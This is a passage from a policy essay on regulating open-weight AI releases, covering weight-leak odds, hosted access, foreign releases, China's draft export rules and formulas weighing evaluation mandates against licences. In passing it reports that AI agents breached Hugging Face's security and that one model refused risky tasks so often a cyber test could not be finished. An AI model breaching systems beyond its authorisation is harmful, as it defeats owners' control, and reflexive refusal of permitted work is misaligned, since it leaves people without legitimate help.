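Some recipients are more careful than others, and the overall chance of a leak depends on the sum of their individual risks. If 45 of the 50 had a yearly risk of 0.5% and the other five had 5.5%, the chance of a leak over 90 days would still be 12%. Leaving out those five would cut it to about 5%. Checking recipients' security may therefore help more than shortening the wait by a few weeks.

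One per cent may also be far too low. LLaMA leaked within a week, and a leak that fast would be as likely as not only if nk were about 36, which would take 3,600 recipients at 1% each or 360 at 10%. But one famous leak can't establish the rate, because weights that stay private rarely make the news. Kimi K3's launch partners, for example, kept its weights private until the release.

A leak halfway through a wait ends secrecy only for the remaining half. With 50 recipients at 1% each, leaks would shorten the secrecy of a 90-day wait by about five days on average, counting the cases without a leak. A leak also takes away the developer's option not to publish, which is a larger loss that the average doesn't measure. For example, if the weights leak in the fourth week, the developer can't withhold them when tests in the sixth show that they are too dangerous to publish.

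### Keeping the copies few

Hosted access avoids most of this risk because users receive answers but not the weights. If only the developer and one cloud company hold the weights, the chance of a leak over 90 days is about 0.5% on the same assumptions. Outsiders can break into a hosted service, as they did with Mythos, but without the weights they can use the model only until the developer shuts them out. Rivals can also distil the model, which copies some of its capability without a leak.

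Testers can often fine-tune the model on machines that the developer or the agency controls. If they must have their own copy, the law could require them to encrypt it, record every access and delete it after the test. The same duties should cover any site that receives the weights before publication. A developer that uploads weights to Hugging Face early, for example, also relies on that site's security, which OpenAI's agents breached in July 2026.

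The developer could give each recipient a slightly different copy, so that a leak can be traced to its source. Mensch did not say whether miqu's watermark had identified the customer. Compression or further training may weaken these marks. Each marked copy would also have its own digital fingerprint, so a developer that has to certify which file it tested would need to register every copy. Tracing can't undo a leak, but it gives recipients a reason to be careful and helps a court decide who should pay.

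The law should also specify what a developer does after a leak. The developer could have 24 hours to tell the agency which version leaked and what that version can do. It would then immediately offer the same version to approved defenders, since attackers may already have it. Hosting sites would remove copies reported by the developer or the agency, which would at least slow casual users.

It is harder to decide whether the wait should continue after a leak. Continuing it keeps lawful users from a model that criminals can get from a torrent, but ending it automatically would let a developer avoid the wait by leaking its own model. VentureBeat reported that some users suspected Mistral of leaking miqu itself, because the company often released models without notice. A better rule would keep the wait in force unless the agency finds that the final weights are widely available and that the developer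 met its security duties. Under that rule, the leak of an old, compressed model like miqu would not shorten the wait for its successor.

### Releases from abroad

Z.AI released the weights of GLM-5.2 the day after the Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The licence lets anyone use and modify the weights. Lawfare calls the release the market's reply and reports that Z.AI advertised the model's borderless access. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen.

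Z.AI must have had GLM-5.2 nearly ready before the order, so the order explains the marketing better than the release. GLM-5.2 was also an incomplete substitute. According to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, CAISI judged it comparable overall to Claude Opus 4.6, which was about six months old. In May, CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best models. In July, Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard, which suggested a smaller gap.

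People who can't get an American model can use a foreign one, and many already do. The National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that sends users' requests to many different models. Qwen was the base for about 40% of new derivatives on Hugging Face. Foreign models may also have weaker safeguards. CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) lists sophisticated coding skills, a low price and a lack of guardrails among K3's features. A law that delayed a well-tested American model could push some users towards a riskier one.

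Tech Policy Press quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says that people share published weights around the world in minutes and that an American ban would stop only legitimate American users. The article itself argues that a mandatory safety review means little unless the government can restrict the models that fail. Peng's objection is strongest against a ban on weights that are already public. A required delay applies before release, while the developer still has the only copy, but it works only if the government has authority over that developer.

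### What a government can still reach

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints, where a government can interrupt access. For a foreign model, one obvious chokepoint is the company that runs it for other people. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), from the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, opposes export controls that fail in their aims, but it also says that firms providing access to models are often best placed to act.

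Hosting companies matter most for very large models. At four bits each, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes. Just loading them would fill the memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips, so most people who want K3 will rent access to it. A law could forbid domestic hosts to offer a foreign model until it had gone through the same wait as a domestic one. With a 90-day wait, anyone could still have downloaded K3's weights after eleven days, but American cloud companies would have had to wait another 79 days to offer it.

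This would stop foreign developers from gaining American cloud customers by skipping the wait. It would do much less to stop attackers, who could rent servers abroad or run a smaller model on their own computers. It could also delay defenders, so hosts would need permission to serve incident responders during the wait.

Government buyers could refuse any model whose developer had skipped the required delay or an independent test. That would give Mistral, which tested Large 4 with governments, a commercial reason to comply, but it would give none to a Chinese developer with little hope of selling to the US government.

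Export law gives the United States more power over a model before publication than after. A January 2025 rule would have controlled the weights of the largest models but exempted published weights, and the government withdrew it that May. The letter to Anthropic in June 2026 relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on rules about foreign military intelligence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes as novel the department's claim that giving access to a model counts as an export. Officials might try a similar letter to delay an American open-weight release, but it would be of little use against a company in Beijing.

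### China's draft export rules

The Chinese government has that power over its own developers. Those developers already face strict content controls and a licensing regime (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026), but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have all published weights under those rules.

In July 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cited a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI and discussed curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026). A month later, Cheung and Wang (2026) described an emerging three-level policy in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*. Developers would release basic capabilities freely, frontier capabilities would face a security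 review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. Webster (2026) was more cautious in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, because observers had predicted a crackdown since January 2025 and the open releases had continued.

On 16 October, China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would require a licence to export the core technology of certain large models, including their weights. It covers models trained with at least 10^26 operations, models with at least 2 trillion parameters, and models that rank in the world's top ten on any of several measures. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold by 20 October. The largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four models exceeded the parameter threshold, including Kimi K3 and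 Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. The ranking test could cover many more, because the draft names no ranking body and includes measures such as how often people use a model.

For open releases, however, the licence may be little more than a formality. Technology already in the public domain is exempt, and an "automatic authorization" may be available for open-sourcing, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). A Chinese Academy of Sciences researcher, writing in Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), calls the effect "immediate approval upon filing". If officials apply the rule that way, it will amount to a registration requirement. But automatic approval suggests that they regard the first publication of weights as an export. They could therefore restrict open releases later by withdrawing that approval,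 without changing any threshold.

The draft treats hosted access more leniently than the transfer of weights. Foreigners could use a restricted model through an app or API without a licence, but running the model on servers abroad would count as an export. That export could qualify for automatic approval if the Chinese provider owns the servers, according to The Straits Times.

Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before transferring any of the listed technologies, a requirement that applies until the new rules take effect. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) says this requirement covers licensing model weights to foreign users, and warns companies not to treat the proposed relief for open-source releases as in force. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-sourcing. The consultation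 closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the rules as a proposal on 3 December.

In the short term, the draft could speed up Chinese releases. ChinaTalk points out that companies have a reason to publish their largest models before the rules become final, since weights already public are exempt. They could also keep new models just under 2 trillion parameters. Even a stricter final version might not give outsiders time to test a model, because an export licence controls where technology goes and need not require a hosted period or an independent evaluation.

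### When a national delay still helps

A national delay keeps a capability from attackers only until someone else publishes comparable weights. Suppose an American model is six months ahead of every foreign open-weight model and foreign developers keep up their pace. A 90-day wait then withholds the capability for all 90 days. If the lead is only one month, the wait withholds it for 30 days, and for the other 60 it mainly sends users to foreign models. If comparable foreign weights are already available, the wait mainly sends users to them from the first day. Commey models the arrival of a substitute as a matter of chance, using a substitution rate, which is more realistic because nobody outside a foreign laboratory knows when it will release a model.

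By CAISI's estimates, an American company that published weights equal to the best closed models would have been six to eight months ahead of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. A company that published a model at GLM-5.2's level would have had no lead. If several countries agreed to impose the same delay, there would be fewer possible substitutes, but the agreement would protect little if it left out China. Just Security makes a similar point about export controls, which it says may gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI.

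The law could let a developer end its wait early by showing that comparable foreign weights are public. The comparison should measure the capability that justified the delay, because two models with the same overall score can differ greatly in hacking or biology. Both models should be tested after hostile fine-tuning. If the agency did not dispute the evidence within ten days, the developer could publish.

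Even then, a short minimum wait would be worth keeping, because a foreign substitute doesn't reveal the faults peculiar to the new model.

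## How much of a licence's benefit do these measures capture, and at what cost to openness?

Unlike most intermediate mandates, a licence can stop a developer that is determined to publish. But that power matters only when someone has found a danger and the developer wants to go ahead anyway. It helps to separate this power from a licence's other functions when judging how much benefit is lost with a lighter measure.

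### Five parts of a licence's benefit

A licensing authority can find dangers before release, usually by demanding tests, and it can block the release or impose conditions, such as the removal of a dangerous capability. The prospect of refusal also deters careless work, because a developer that has spent $100 million on training has a lot to lose. While the authority decides, others have time to prepare.

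The table assumes a well-drafted version of each measure, with tests on the final weights before publication.

| Measure | Finds danger | Stops release | Imposes conditions | Deters careless work | Gives others time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | Only what the developer's own tests find | No | Only those in the standard | Yes, if audits and fines are strict enough | No |
| Waiting period | What hosted use reveals | Only delays it | No | Slightly, since users may expose faults | Yes |
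| Staged release | What hosted users and approved researchers find | Delays it, then needs a court | Yes, before each stage | Yes, since each step needs recorded evidence | Yes |
| Third-party evaluation | Yes, including the effects of hostile fine-tuning | No | Recommends them | Yes, through a public report | A few weeks |
| Review window | Yes, with classified knowledge | One extension, then needs a court | Can ask for repairs | Slightly | A few weeks, for those the government tells |

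A law can provide most of the four parts of a licence's benefit without requiring a licence. The main gap is the power to stop a release. Without that power, conditions on release are also weaker, because a developer can ignore a request to fix the model.

### A formula for the gap

Suppose that a licence and a mandate detect dangers equally well, and that the licensing authority refuses every dangerous model it detects. Count the harm that the licence prevents as 1. Under the mandate, a share v of warned developers hold back, which prevents all the harm from their models. The rest publish, but the warning lets people prepare, and this averts a share m of the harm from those models. The mandate therefore captures

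v + (1 − v)m

of the licence's benefit. If v is 0.6 and m is 0.3, that is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72, or 72%. If both are 0.1, it is only 19%.

| Share of warned developers who hold back (v) | m = 0.1 | m = 0.3 | m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% | 37% | 55% |
| 0.3 | 37% | 51% | 65% |
| 0.6 | 64% | 72% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 93% | 95% |

To capture at least half the benefit, a mandate needs a v of about 0.44 when m is 0.1, or 0.29 when m is 0.3.

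The speed of software repairs gives a rough idea of m. By Commey's formula, defenders had an 8% to 18% chance of finishing repairs within 30 days and a 21% to 42% chance within 90 days. An m of 0.3 is therefore plausible for a long wait before releasing a model that is good at hacking, but 0.1 is closer for a 30-day wait or for most biological dangers. Repairs finished after publication would raise both estimates of m somewhat.

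In the formula, v must be a share of the harm, not a share of the companies. If nine of ten warned developers hold back but the tenth has a model that accounts for half the harm, v is 0.5 instead of 0.9. With m at 0.1, the mandate then captures 55% of the licence's benefit instead of 91%.

The formula also overstates the benefit of licences, because in practice an authority would sometimes approve a dangerous model under political pressure or by mistake. Suppose it refuses only 80% of the dangerous models it detects, and warnings avert 30% of the harm from the rest. The licence then prevents 86% of the harm, and the mandate's 72% is about five-sixths of that. Releases of comparable weights abroad, for example in Beijing, would reduce the benefit of both measures, since neither an American licence nor an American mandate can stop them.

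### Have warned developers held back?

Developers have held models back several times, but mostly when they could still sell access. OpenAI did not publish the weights of GPT-3 in 2020. OpenAI (2024) explained to NTIA that it could not adjust access to published weights if harmful uses appeared, and that selling hosted access helped pay for its research. Anthropic likewise restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* argues that, unlike GPT-2, Mythos came with real evidence of danger.

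In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing a model's release for that reason. OpenAI only postponed the release, though, and began rolling Astra out on 3 September, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

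There is less evidence about open weights. When OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025, its head of research, Aidan Clark, wrote that "This one can't be deprecated", as The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports. OpenAI postponed the release to run more tests, not because a test had gone badly, and the results then supported publication. The case therefore shows that a developer will delay a release to wait for test results, but not what it would do if those results were bad.

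Meta comes closer. AI Frontiers reports that Meta delayed its largest open model, Llama Behemoth, and cited "novel safety concerns" as a reason to keep its most capable future models closed. But Özcan and colleagues note that the Llama 4 series, which included Behemoth, had performed below expectations, so Meta may also have had commercial reasons.

Z.AI may have become more cautious since releasing GLM-5.2, as it gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners before publishing the weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests of GLM-5.2 by SaferAI, a safety non-profit. The model was only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biological tasks, and it refused none of the risky tasks SaferAI set it. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test. SaferAI's findings came out after GLM-5.2's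 release, so the release doesn't show a developer ignoring a warning, and nothing shows that the findings prompted Z.AI to share GLM-5.3 with partners first.

Other releases suggest a low v. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta published Llama 4 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. They also compare Opus 4, which Anthropic had flagged as a possible chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risk, with the May 2025 update of DeepSeek's R1. The updated R1 scored higher on general benchmarks, yet DeepSeek published its weights with few constraints. This comparison is weak evidence at best, because a high general score doesn't prove that R1 was equally dangerous in biology, and DeepSeek may never have received a warning.

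Developers can also weaken their promises under competition. Axios reports that Anthropic had committed to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but rolled the commitment back in February 2026.

The only case with a usable count is the outside review of OpenAI's gpt-oss study. OpenAI acted on half of the reviewers' recommendations and three-quarters of the most urgent ones, which would put v at 0.5 or 0.75. Both figures are probably too high, because a developer gives up much less by changing a study than by cancelling a launch.

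None of this supports a precise value for v. For a company that sells hosted access, v could well be above one half, because the company can keep the weights private and still earn money from the model. A company whose whole strategy is open release would lose much more by withholding them, and none of these cases is a well-documented example of such a company doing so after its model failed a dangerous-capability test. A mandate should raise v above what voluntary practice suggests, since a developer that releases weights despite a public warning risks losing customers and gives future plaintiffs good evidence.

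### What openness would lose

Nobody has measured the economic value of capable open-weight models well. Özcan and colleagues cite a European Commission estimate that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU's economy, and another study's projection that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. Those figures cover much more than AI models. They also estimate the total value of openness, whereas a 90-day wait removes only the benefit users would have gained in those 90 days.

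The evidence that people use open weights is better than the evidence of how much they gain from them. By August 2025, developers had shared 140,000 derivatives of Meta's Llama models and 38,000 of Mistral's, according to AI Frontiers. Hugging Face's security team relied on an open-weight model after the July 2026 attack, but that model was already public, so a waiting period for new releases would not have made it unavailable.

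Delay is the easiest burden to calculate, since a 90-day wait adds about three months to the lag between open and closed models. Compliance costs depend on the size of the developer. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI said that assessing a model that takes hundreds of millions of dollars to build would cost at most a small fraction of that amount. For small training runs, it thought an assessment could take a substantial fraction of the budget and discourage new developers, and it recommended exempting them.

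Start-ups fear losing the open-weight models they build on. ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) reports that Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association said a ban on such models would be "an existential threat to hundreds of companies". A mandate would be less of a threat to most of those companies, because they use open models instead of training them, and every model already published would stay in place. It would put the few companies that train capable models and can't afford the tests at greater risk, unless the law exempts less capable models or pays for the testing.

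A mandate could also increase reliance on foreign models, but the United States already relied on them without one. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, counted about 20 laboratories releasing good models in each of the United States and China in November 2025. Many of the American models were smaller and had stricter licence terms, so they had much less influence. A delay would add to this disadvantage mainly for the few American companies that publish large models.

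Openness would suffer most if a mandate became a licence. Congress made that change openly for new chemicals, and the backlog followed. Officials can also make it informally, as critics say they did with GPT-5.6. AI Frontiers reports that Congress has repeatedly considered bills that would allow open release of frontier models only if they are judged low-risk. Such a rule would be easier to adopt if a testing agency already existed. According to The Straits Times, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed an independent regulator that would give AI companies a significant say over safety reviews. That might keep reviews short, but the companies with the largest say could be competitors of the open-weight developers under review.

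An example shows what a licence's extra protection might cost. Suppose that developers file 40 capable models a year, that two are dangerous, and that the agency finishes 30% of its tests late. Under a licence, the late models can't come out. If they wait an extra 120 days on average, the harmless ones lose

38 × 0.3 × 120 = 1,368 days

between them each year. Under a mandate they lose none of those days, but 30% of the dangerous models come out untested. With v at 0.6 and m at 0.3, the mandate's share of the licence's benefit falls from 72% to about 50%. On average 0.6 dangerous models would come out untested, and developers would publish another 0.56 despite a warning. The licence would stop all 1.16, so each dangerous release it prevents costs harmless models about 1,180 days of delay.

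That trade-off is very good if "dangerous" means that a model could help someone start a pandemic, but very bad if it means that the model writes somewhat better fraudulent emails. People who disagree about licences often have different dangers in mind.

### A power to block

The case for a power to block is strongest in biology, where preparation may avert almost none of the harm. In a July 2026 post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a sufficiently capable model might help people turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly, using widely available materials. Defence would take years even if it went as well as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid vaccines. If m is close to zero, a mandate captures only v, and everyone's safety depends on whether the least careful developer heeds a warning.

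Amodei therefore wants testing to be mandatory, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would also let officials stop or discourage a release that carries a serious risk of catastrophe. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that his example is the Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft designs before they fly. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers.

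Publishing a model's weights also makes it harder for the developer to detect and stop misuse. OpenAI and Microsoft caught state-backed hackers using the hosted models GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and disrupted their operations. OpenAI pointed out that it could not have done so if the hackers had been running the weights on their own machines.

Opponents reply that the power would be slow, favour its proposers and fail to constrain China. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the US state motor-vehicle offices known for long queues. He predicted that models would pile up waiting for approval and that China would not accept the same constraints, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Axios reports that he and other critics see a risk of regulatory capture, since closed-model companies gain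 when open models face more scrutiny. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* calls Anthropic's position defensible in principle, but hints that it suits a company with plenty of capital.

Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to check its argument, not to reject it. China is the harder problem. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to work, and that the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree to it. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because China would benefit too. Without such cooperation, an American power to block releases protects people only from capabilities that no foreign open-weight model has.

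Which models the proposal covers matters as much as how strict it is. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's June framework would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Llama 3.1 405B would have exceeded that threshold and gpt-oss would not, although OpenAI tested gpt-oss more carefully for misuse than most developers test their models. Anthropic (2026) said in the framework that it was more confident about some parts than others. Anthropic's later draft bill, which would require the government to persuade a judge before halting a model, is much closer to a mandate short of licensing.

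### Duties that rise with the danger

The tiers that Özcan and colleagues propose give a warned developer options between full publication and no release. Some developers that would ignore a call to withhold the weights might accept restricted access for a few months, so tiers could raise v without giving anyone the power to refuse a release.

Özcan and colleagues also argue that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety, because developers keep publishing more capable models and a government that waits for proof may get it too late. Developers also cannot rely on their licence terms to prevent misuse. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but military users allegedly adapted its models anyway.

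Advocates of stricter rules reply that voluntary tiers depend on the same developers whose judgement is in doubt, and that any approved researcher could leak the weights. Advocates of openness reply that someone has to set the thresholds, and that a developer just above one faces a much heavier burden than a rival just below it. Özcan and colleagues themselves accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them. If an authority decides which models are too dangerous, the top tier is a licence, so the law should define that tier narrowly.

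### Openness unless there is proof of harm

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026), a letter also signed by Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and about 20 other organisations, opposes "premature restrictions" on open models. The signatories argue that closed models are not safe by default, since outsiders can break into them or may be unable to see how they fail, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also argue that open weights let many teams find and repair weaknesses, and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'. They want protections based on "real and demonstrated harms".

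AI Frontiers also argues that a forecast of harm should count for less when nobody is confident in it, and that governments don't restrict groceries or electricity because of unproven risks. Others can also reduce the danger, such as banks that block suspicious payments and laboratories that screen DNA orders. Liability and export rules fall hardest on open developers because, unlike closed companies, they can't control their models.

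The signatories also concede that developers lose control of weights after release. This makes demonstrated harm a poor trigger, since the weights that caused it will have already spread. Amodei agrees with much of the letter, but doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and wants each model tested to settle the question. In August 2025, AI Frontiers claimed that the best models gave attackers only negligible advantages, but this was hard to maintain for hacking after Mythos.

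Commercial interest doesn't fully explain the letter either. None of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*). But OpenAI and Google, which do sell such access, signed later (The Indian Express, *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*).

Neither document rules out mandatory evaluation. The letter argues against prohibiting open weights and calls for rigorous evaluation, without saying whether the law should require it. The AI Frontiers piece would accept, if necessary, compulsory third-party evaluation before release, shared findings and a documented decision. It sees few good public-interest objections to this transparency, and argues that early warning would make governments less likely to overreact. It mainly objects to a fixed gap between open and closed models, and to anyone other than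 the developer having the final say on release.

### Adding a short power to stop a release

An evaluation mandate leaves one hole that neither warnings nor preparation can fill: the developer that reads a bad report and publishes anyway. A short emergency power could close most of it. Let q be the share of those releases that the government stops in time and keeps stopped, through a court or because the developer gives in. The combination then captures

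1 − (1 − v)(1 − q)(1 − m)

The table uses the two sets of values from before. The longer wait for defenders raises m by 0.2, which is an assumption.

| Design | v = 0.6, m = 0.3 | v = 0.1, m = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation alone | 72% | 19% |
| Evaluation and a longer wait for defenders | 80% | 37% |
| Evaluation and an emergency power, q = 0.5 | 86% | 60% |
| Evaluation and an emergency power, q = 0.7 | 92% | 76% |
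| All three, q = 0.7 | 94% | 81% |

If q is 0.7, the emergency power adds 20 percentage points when most developers are responsible and 57 when few are. That makes it a good safeguard when v is unknown. It should also cause little delay for harmless models. If officials wrongly stopped 5% of the 38 harmless models for 45 days each, the total delay would be about 86 days, compared with 1,368 under the overloaded licence.

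q can be high only if the government has the report before the weights are public. It would be low for the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, because the Act's verifiers report every six months regardless of release dates. A law could instead require ten days between the evaluator's report and publication of the weights, so that officials have time to act. Stopping the release also requires further action before the order expires. If the order lapses after 45 days and the developer then publishes, it has only given defenders some extra time.

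Late tests would still reduce the benefit. If 30% of models were released untested, the 92% would fall to 64% and the 76% to 53%. The agency should therefore be able to extend the deadline once for models that score high on a short automated test, while the others should be released on schedule.

The power could become a licence in practice if officials routinely renewed orders or threatened to issue them to extract promises from developers. The law should limit the power to named catastrophic harms, require officials to publish their reasons with the dangerous details removed, and end each order after 45 days unless a judge extends it. The judge should see the test results, and the developer should be able to challenge them.

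Each additional way of finding dangers adds less, because some of what it finds has already been found. Suppose an evaluation finds half of a model's dangers and a 90-day hosted period finds 31%. If the two are independent, together they find 1 − 0.5 × 0.69, or about 66%, and less if they tend to find the same dangers. A hosted period is still useful alongside an evaluation when it adds no delay, so the law should let them run at the same time. For a model well below the open-weight frontier, even running them together is too much, and self-certification with a short public test would probably be enough.
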